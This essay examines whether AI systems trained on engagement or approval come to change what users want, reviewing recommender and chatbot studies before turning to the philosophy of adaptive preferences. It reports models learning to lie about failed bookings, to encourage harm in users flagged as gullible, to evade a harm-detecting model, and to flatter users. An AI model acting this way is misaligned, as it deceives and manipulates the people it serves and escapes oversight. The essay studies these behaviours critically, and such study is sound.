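D = Σ E[ r(xₜ; uₜ) − r(xₜ; uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ) ]

Here xₜ is the item the user chooses at step *t*, uₜ is the user's preferences at that step, and r is how engaging someone with given preferences would find the item. The designer compares the rating from uₜ with the rating from uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ, a set of preferences the designer trusts. The two trusted sets Carroll and colleagues use are the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have developed if the recommendations had been random. With the weights they chose, the recommender's score is an equal mix of three ratings, one from the user's current preferences and one from each trusted set.

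| Preferences used to rate the session | Considers only the next choice | Plans ahead | Plans ahead, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement, but by their original preferences, its users would have seen almost no value in what it recommended. The penalty corrected this and reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but it could matter to a company that sells advertising.

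To apply the penalty before release, a company has to predict how a new recommender would change people. Carroll and colleagues trained a model to do this from records of past choices. A recommender trained on the model's predictions scored 15.5 on the three ratings combined, close to the 16.1 scored by one trained directly on the simulated users. Real people would be harder to predict, and the method needs an assumption about how their choices reflect their preferences. The penalty also discourages changes that users would welcome. Carroll and colleagues say they chose conditions in which the incentive to manipulate would show.

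Even a weak influence might matter if it is repeated often enough. In simulations by Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023, *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*), an AI drastically changed people's values even though its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. But a simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions about people, so it can't show how often a real recommender finds a change in preferences that raises its score.

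### Language models trained on approval

Chatbots have more ways to influence people than recommenders do, because they can argue, reassure and lie. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to earn a thumbs-up. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round, the researchers trained the model to give more answers like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst.

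| Task | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for something harmful that the user already wanted to do | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the failure | To claim that it had made the booking, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
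| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, but only some of it resembles changing a desire. In the therapy-style conversations, the model served a desire the user already had, though not one most people would want a therapist to serve. When it lied about a booking, it gave the user subjective satisfaction without objective satisfaction, as with the contented father whose daughter is in the ravine.

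Talking the user out of the trip most closely matches Muehlhauser and Helm's prediction. The assistant could not meet the desire because the tool had failed, so it tried to weaken it, for instance by asking whether the user was sure about New York in such weather. Williams and colleagues then filtered the training data, removing conversations that a second model judged harmful. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder for the second model to detect.

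Most people might not reward a therapist for encouraging a drug habit. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version in which only 2% of users did, and the background notes given to the model described these users as gullible or overdependent on it. The model learned to encourage the harmful behaviour in those users and behaved properly with everyone else. The researchers report that the result did not depend on the notes calling anyone gullible. The trained model scored about the same as before training on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). Mixing in safety training data did little to prevent the problem, even when it made up three quarters of the data.

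No people took part in these experiments, so no person's desires changed. Williams and colleagues also decided what the simulated users would reward, and they admit that the advice task was unrealistic. Longer conversations, of up to ten steps, did not clearly make the model more harmful, although in theory planning further ahead should strengthen the incentive. They attribute this result to unstable training. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour.

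Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested a related effect on real people in the same year. After training on human feedback, a model was no better at its tasks but was better at convincing evaluators who had only a few minutes to check its answers. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for questions on a text and 18 for programming problems. Training on approval changed the evaluators' beliefs, but the researchers did not study what they wanted.

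### Chatbots that agree too readily

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI explained why in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Its training had included an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, but other changes made at the same time may also have contributed. Before the release, users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt it was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at the time and released the update anyway.

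So a company that trained a model partly on real users' approval got some of the behaviour that Williams and colleagues had produced in simulation. But the company's account describes what the model did and doesn't measure how it affected users. Flattery also earns approval immediately, so training would have favoured it even if it changed nobody's beliefs or desires. The flattery therefore need not be user tampering.

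Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured both the flattery and its effects. They gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. In all 2,000 cases, other Reddit users had decided that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models still sided with the poster 51% of the time. On more general requests for advice, they endorsed what the person had done 47% more often than human advisers. The human answers came from Reddit and professional advice columnists, so they probably reflect American norms.

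Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people read about a dispute and an AI's reply to it, and answered as if they were the person who had asked. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. In both experiments, the AI was sycophantic for some people and readier to disagree for others. In the second experiment, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects in the first experiment were larger.

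The researchers measured changes in beliefs and intentions, but didn't check whether the participants later apologised. Someone who thinks he did nothing wrong has no reason to apologise, even if he wants to keep the friendship as much as before. The experiments compared one chatbot with another, so part of the difference may be because the more critical chatbot made people doubt themselves. The researchers also made the chatbot sycophantic on purpose, so the experiments show how sycophancy affects people but not why a model would learn it.

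The ratings may be one reason for this. People rated the sycophantic answers about 9% better, trusted the sycophantic AI more, and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained an AI on those ratings would make it more sycophantic and its users surer that they were right, without intending either.

### A month with a friendly chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most useful experiment on desires themselves. The researchers used Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking to test whether people could come to want a friendly chatbot more while enjoying it less.

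The researchers found a pattern of activity inside a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, that accompanied attempts to form a relationship with the user, such as joking, claiming to have feelings and taking a personal interest in the user. They added or subtracted this pattern to make five versions of the model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. They then randomly assigned 2,028 adults, representative of the UK population, to one version each. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal and emotional matters or British politics. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

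The table compares the warmer versions with the colder ones over the month, on scales from 0 to 100.

| What people reported | Difference, warmer minus colder |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was, first conversation | +11 |
| How engaging the AI was, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
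| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Belief that AI is really conscious | +4.9 |

People gradually found the warm versions less engaging and the cold versions more engaging. But those who talked to the warm versions were sadder when conversations ended and had a stronger intention to seek AI companionship later. Talking about emotional matters raised that intention by a further 7.5 points. Among people who had only one conversation, the chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on that intention a month later.

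The intention to seek AI companionship is the closest thing in any of these studies to a changed desire. It is also the kind of desire that a machine would favour, since a company can supply more chatbot conversation very cheaply. But the change in desire may be smaller than it looks, because someone who already wanted company might have learned that a chatbot can provide some, which would change only her belief about how to get it.

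Kirk and colleagues also sorted people by how their wanting and liking changed over the month. Both rose for 45%. For 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependence. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one. Among people who also discussed emotional matters, the figure was one for every 11. The researchers measured wanting by the sadness people reported when conversations ended. This sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and it is not quite the same as the wanting that makes a cocaine user press a button without knowing why.

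The test of behaviour gave a less clear result. At the end of the month, people could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. Moderately warm versions got the most goodbyes, but many people also said goodbye to the coldest version, so warm and cold versions did not differ significantly overall.

The warm versions made people feel slightly better straight after a conversation but had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, possibly because the political conversations helped. Compared with people in a separate study who had only one conversation, the political group was better off and the emotional group was about the same, but Kirk and colleagues had not assigned people to the two studies at random. Letting the chatbot remember earlier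 conversations mostly made no difference.

Kirk and colleagues set the chatbot's warmth themselves, so it did not become friendly to make anyone attached to it. They argue that ordinary training could have a similar result, because developers usually collect ratings after short conversations, when warmth is most appealing. They also had a language model score 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on relationship-seeking, and the scores rose by nearly a point a year on a 10-point scale. The typical 2025 model was a little less warm than the version of their chatbot that had the greatest effect on attachment.

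If this is how it happens, people would end up wanting more of what the company sells, but it wouldn't be user tampering by Kasirzadeh and Evans' test, because training on ratings of a first conversation would favour a warm chatbot even if warmth never changed what anyone wanted. Training a system on whether users came back month after month would directly reward it for making them want more.

### Changes in real conversations

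Experiments can show that a chatbot is able to change people, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of it in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of them worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, Claude models read and classified the conversations. In a check against human ratings, the models' ratings were nearly always within one level on a four-level scale.

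Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations in which someone might form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not authentically their own, or act against their values. Severe risks were rare, and the most common, that of false beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind.

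They separately counted cases where the harm seemed to have happened:

| What changed | Signs that it had happened | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The user accepted a false belief and often acted on it | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user did as the AI suggested and regretted it | About 1 in 5,600 |
| Value judgements | The user recognised a judgement as not their own | None found |

Some users came to believe in elaborate conspiracies against them, which the chatbot had confirmed, and cut off relationships as a result. Others sent partners or relatives messages the chatbot had written, then told it they regretted doing so, in words like "it wasn't me".

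Value judgements are the category nearest to desires, so the absence of any cases there is the result that matters most here. It is weak evidence that such changes don't occur, because the method could detect a change only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. A person whose values had changed would probably see nothing to complain about, just as Alice was satisfied once her assistant had eased her worries about her health.

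The study also can't show that the chatbot caused the beliefs it confirmed. Many users arrived with suspicions and asked it to agree, and some might have reached the same conclusions alone. Among users who gave feedback, conversations with at least a moderate risk became more common from late 2024 to late 2025, especially after May 2025. New models came out that month, but the mix of people giving feedback may also have changed, and Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know the reason for the increase.

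Users gave a thumbs-up to the risky conversations more often than to others. Even a model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes rated the riskier ones higher. Sharma and colleagues suggest that short-term approval may be a poor guide to what people want in the long run, but also that many people may simply like to defer. Nearly all the users who got moral verdicts from the chatbot had asked for them. If someone wants to be told whether to leave her husband, a chatbot satisfies her desire by telling her. Asking her repeatedly what matters to her instead may be an attempt to change that desire.

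## When is changing what someone wants good for them?

Trying to change someone's desire can be kind. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke gives the example of Ann, a teenager who longs to be a pop star but sings so badly that lessons won't help. If her parents care whether her desires are satisfied, they should try to interest her in something else, such as painting or sport. Years later, Ann wants to spend her honeymoon in the mountains and her fiancé Ben wants the sea. They can afford only one trip and want to take it together, so a friend who persuaded one of them to want the other's choice would be doing both a favour.

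Muehlhauser and Helm's machine also changes desires that conflict or that it can't satisfy. But Ann's parents use ordinary means, and our approval may depend on that. If they removed her ambition by secretly putting a drug in her tea, far fewer people would approve, even if she ended up with the same desires either way.

### The case for accepting some rewiring

Some old traditions recommend changing one's desires. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus told his students to want events to happen as they do happen. Buddhism teaches that craving is a cause of suffering and that the way to end suffering is to let go of craving. On either view, someone who trained herself to stop wanting a house by the sea might be better off than someone who bought one. But neither tradition aims to satisfy as many desires as possible. Stoics value virtue and Buddhists value freedom from craving, so neither would necessarily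 approve of a machine that replaced one strong craving with another.

Adaptive preferences are preferences that people form in response to the options they have. The philosopher Donald Bruckner, whom Zinke cites, argued in 2009 that many of them are rational, and he judged them by whether the person endorses them on reflection. If a runner loses the use of her legs and comes to love chess, it would be odd to tell her that she would be better off still longing to run.

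In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), the philosopher David Pearce proposed using biotechnology to redesign the brain's reward system so that nobody suffers and differences in happiness guide behavior as pain does now. He argues that this could leave people's values largely intact. If he is right, his plan wouldn't have to change anyone's desires. But it challenges the idea that nobody should alter the reward system, because leaving it alone means accepting the suffering it produces.

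A defender of rewiring can ask what is wrong with the woman's life after the machine makes her love her armchair. She has what she wants, she isn't mistaken about any facts, and on reflection she is glad. A desire theorist who thinks she is worse off has to name something she lacks.

Zinke imagines a "preference adjustment machine" that deletes every unsatisfied preference, then makes people want whatever is already true as strongly as possible. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, people will passionately want it to be even. No scientific progress could satisfy their desires more completely. Zinke finds the idea of plugging everyone into this machine counterintuitive, but allows that some readers may be happy to accept it.

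### Adapting to what is available

The best-known criticism of adaptive preferences is in Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title refers to the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. That fox has a false belief, but he might instead have simply stopped wanting grapes. In a preface to the 2016 edition, Richard Holton explains that Elster would still object, because a psychological drive would have changed the fox's desires without his noticing, whereas a Stoic decides to fit her desires to the world.

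Elster also has two objections to a utilitarian who would count the fox's new desire as satisfied. First, if people can adapt to anything, any way of treating them will satisfy them, so the theory gives no basis for choosing among treatments. Second, the fox would have been better off with the grapes. A machine with limited resources could easily choose among treatments, though, by picking whichever used the fewest resources.

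Adaptation also gives an AI a way to change desires without drugs or surgery. It could make the coast tedious to reach and never mention a cottage for sale, until the woman stopped thinking about the sea. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) describe a milder version, which behavioural scientists call "sludge". It includes making an action slow or needlessly complicated. They add that people tend to prefer activities they find easy, and often start doing something before they prefer it. An AI that controlled what was convenient could therefore influence what people wanted without trying to persuade them.

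The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worry that people who have adapted to poverty or oppression may report more wellbeing than their circumstances warrant, as Robeyns explains in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. Sen cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Widows were notoriously deprived, but only about one in forty described her health as poor or indifferent, compared with almost half the widowers. The survey measured how people judged their health, not what they wanted, but someone who doesn't think she is ill has less reason to want a doctor.

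Nussbaum describes women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They apparently saw nothing to protest about until a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation. The programme gave them desires that nobody had yet satisfied. A machine that maximised desire satisfaction would have had a reason to cancel the programme, unless it planned to supply the water. The case is also a problem for desire theorists, because the women seem to have been better off for learning to want more.

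Adaptation may not be bad in itself. A widow who made peace with an incurable illness might be better off than one who raged against it. If she could have been treated, the harm seems to be that she went without treatment and that her contentment made this easier to overlook. *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* distinguishes giving up a desire because it only brings frustration from deciding that the thing was never desirable. Someone who stops pining for a former lover may still think she was wonderful, and might want her again if she came back, whereas the fox who thinks the grapes are sour would leave them even if he could reach them.

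### Overriding the earlier self

The woman's earlier self would have hated what the machine did, and a desire theorist might reply that this counts against the machine's action. Zinke considers a version of this reply based on second-order desires. Ann may want to be a pop star and also want nobody to interfere with that ambition. Changing the ambition would then frustrate the second desire, but the machine can remove that desire first.

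This works only if each desire concerns desires below it. An ordinary wish such as "don't tamper with my mind" seems to cover itself, so removing it would frustrate it. Zinke accepts that such a wish may be possible, but points out that other satisfactions could outweigh it. If the wish has strength 10 and the machine can create fifty satisfied desires of the same strength, total satisfaction still rises sharply.

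Zinke also considers a rule that would satisfy people's actual preferences first and change them only when satisfying them is impossible. In the worked example, the machine would have to follow the selective plan even if rewiring everyone took fewer resources. This rule is hard to justify if only the amount of satisfaction matters, because the preferences people already have then deserve no priority over the ones they could have. The obvious reasons for giving them priority concern autonomy, or being the author of one's own desires, and these are not part of a theory that values only satisfaction.

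A desire theorist can add these reasons by separating what is good for someone from what others are allowed to do to her. A man who hides his friend's cigarettes for a month may benefit his friend and still wrong him. Rewiring the woman might benefit her too, even though nobody had a right to do it. This position is coherent, but it means that desire satisfaction can't be the machine's whole goal, because the machine would also need a test of which changes it may make.

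### Wanting to want something else

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that persons are distinguished by caring about which of their desires move them to act. He contrasted two drug addicts with equally strong cravings. The unwilling addict wants to act on his desire to stay clean, while the willing addict is happy to act on his craving. On a test based on this idea, changing someone's desires is legitimate if it helps them act on the desires they want to act on. Removing the craving would pass this test for the unwilling addict but not for the willing one.

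Doctors can now do something like this with the desire for alcohol. Semaglutide, a weekly injection for diabetes and obesity, imitates GLP-1, a hormone involved in appetite. According to *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* (Singh and Das, 2026), researchers began testing such drugs on heavy drinkers after patients taking them for other reasons unexpectedly lost interest in alcohol.

In *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026) gave semaglutide or a placebo to 108 people with obesity who were seeking treatment for their drinking. Everyone was also offered talking therapy, which covered craving among other things. Over 26 weeks, heavy drinking fell from about 17 days in 30 to about 5 with semaglutide and about 9 with the placebo. Craving, measured on a 30-point scale, fell by 9.2 points with semaglutide and 6.1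 with the placebo. Much of the improvement therefore happened without semaglutide, and the therapy may explain some of it.

It isn't certain that the drug works by changing desire. Nausea affected 57% of the people taking it, compared with 7% of the placebo group, and someone who leaves her wine because she feels sick may still want it. The lower craving scores suggest the drug does more than cause nausea. But Singh and Das report that in a 2026 trial of semaglutide tablets, everyday craving fell while the main outcome, craving provoked by cues in a laboratory, did not improve significantly.

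People who asked for help with drinking probably wanted to crave alcohol less. The test gives a less clear answer for the 48 participants in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues, 2025), which excluded anyone who was seeking treatment or actively trying to cut down. Semaglutide still reduced participants' weekly craving and how much they drank on the days they drank. They had all agreed to take part, but some may not have wanted to crave alcohol less.

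Second-order desires can also be the ones that need to change. Franklin and colleagues mention people who have racist or sexist instincts and wish they didn't, and helping them lose those instincts seems admirable. But a gay teenager whose family has made him ashamed may wish he didn't desire men. Frankfurt's test would favour removing his desire for men, though most of his friends would hope he lost the shame. Franklin and colleagues argue more generally that a weak preference about one's preferences shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one.

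### Agreeing before and approving after

Consent beforehand has the advantage that the machine hasn't yet changed the person who gives it. It also lets people bind themselves, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens.

Consent covers only what people understand they are agreeing to. Someone who takes semaglutide to lose weight has agreed to eat less, but may never have considered that she might stop enjoying a glass of wine with her sister. The problem grows when changes build on one another. A reader of Nora Ammann's work on value change raised the case of Gandhi, who is offered a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% more like a murderer. He might accept because of the good he could do with the money. But each pill makes him more willing to take the next, and a series of voluntary choices could turn him into someone the original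 Gandhi would never have chosen to become.

Approval afterwards avoids the problem of agreeing to something unfamiliar, because the person now knows what the change is like. In ordinary life it is useful evidence. Suppose 90% of people are glad after a change that was good for them, and 30% are glad after one that was bad. Then learning that someone is glad triples the odds that the change was good, since

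P(glad | good) / P(glad | bad) = 0.9 / 0.3 = 3

If a machine can make everyone glad no matter what it has done, both probabilities are 1, and so is their ratio. The woman's gratitude is then no evidence of whether she is better off. Explaining to her exactly what the machine did wouldn't help, because the machine could have made her grateful for that too.

A desire theorist might reply that her approval of the change is what makes it good, rather than evidence of some further good. That would be consistent, but it would also imply that the preference adjustment machine benefits people as long as it makes them approve of the changes.

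### How the change comes about

Ammann looks instead at how people's values change. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, she argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Her examples all end with someone loving jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening carefully and going to concerts until he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love jazz. Both end up with the same taste, so our different reactions must depend on how they acquired it.

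Ammann suggests that the difference lies in how much the person directs the change, and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have gone home at any time. Ammann also considers Finley, who becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender system keeps suggesting videos about it. Nobody coerced Finley, but the company's commercial interests shaped the suggestions, and compulsive viewing may have made it harder for Finley to stop and reconsider. Ammann thinks this case is partly legitimate and partly not.

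One reader objected that some good changes can't safely be stopped halfway, just as it can be dangerous to turn back in the middle of a hanging bridge. Ammann accepts that her test would rule out some changes that many people would welcome, such as making everyone peaceful at the press of a button. She would rather lose those benefits because she thinks abandoning the test risks something much worse. This caution makes more sense for a powerful AI than for a single patient, who can choose an irreversible operation without imposing it on anyone else.

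Franklin and colleagues would also ask people about their "preference-change preferences", meaning which methods of change they accept. A woman who wishes she liked exercise might welcome a friend's encouragement but refuse a brain implant, even though both would give her the same desire. The philosopher Ben Colburn, whom they cite, objects specifically to hidden influences, because people can't understand why they have the resulting preferences. His objection explains what is wrong with the fox's change of heart, but it doesn't explain what would be wrong with a machine that told the woman what it was going to do to her brain.

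Asking people has limits too, because few have a settled view about methods that don't exist yet, and an AI could change their views about a method before using it. The law may not prevent this. Franklin and colleagues quote a draft of the European Union's AI Act that prohibited subliminal techniques only if they distorted someone's behaviour in a way that caused harm. The final version still requires harm or a reasonable likelihood of it. To prosecute the machine's owner, a regulator would have to show that the woman had suffered harm, and she would testify that she hadn't.

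### Where the tests disagree

The table applies the four tests to typical examples. The answers depend on the details, so they are judgements rather than findings.

| Case | Wanted to have the new desires? | Agreed beforehand? | Glad afterwards? | Able to direct or stop the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A child learns to love reading at school | Rarely | No, adults decide | Usually | Partly |
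| A drinker asks for semaglutide to reduce his craving | Yes | Yes | Probably, if it works | Yes |
| A lonely man becomes attached to a persuasive companion chatbot | Probably not | Only to the conversations | Possibly | Partly |
| A machine forces the woman to love her armchair | No | No | Yes | No |

Only the drinker passes every test. The woman passes only the test of approval afterwards, and only because the machine produced her approval. A designer who relied on that test would therefore allow her case, which is the one that most needs preventing.

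Requiring consent or an earlier second-order desire would stop the machine, but it would also rule out much of a child's education. Frankfurt thought very young children had no desires about which of their desires should move them, so their teachers can't use his test. A better defence of education is that it helps children judge their desires for themselves later. Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future, meaning that adults should preserve choices for them to make when they grow up. A girl who learns to read at school can read criticism of her teachers' views. The women in Andhra Pradesh also learned how other people lived, which they could use to judge their new desires.

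The chatbot is harder to classify because someone can keep choosing to use it while gradually losing the ability to stop. The man chose every conversation and could have closed the app after any of them. But if he becomes attached, as some people did in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, stopping becomes harder just when he has more reason to consider it. A friend might notice that he had stopped going out, which wouldn't show up in his own reports of contentment.

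The opposite problem arises when someone takes semaglutide to lose weight and also loses her taste for wine. She may never have wanted or agreed to that change, yet she might be pleased with it, and she can stop the injections. Singh and Das report that no randomised trial has shown lasting protection after treatment ends. That is disappointing for a doctor, but it also means a patient who misses wanting wine may be able to get the desire back.

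Requiring a change to pass several tests would protect people better than relying on one, but an AI would still have a reason to look for changes that only just passed. If the machine needed the woman's consent before altering her desire for the sea, it would do best to ask her on the day she learned what the cottage would cost, when she would be more likely to agree.
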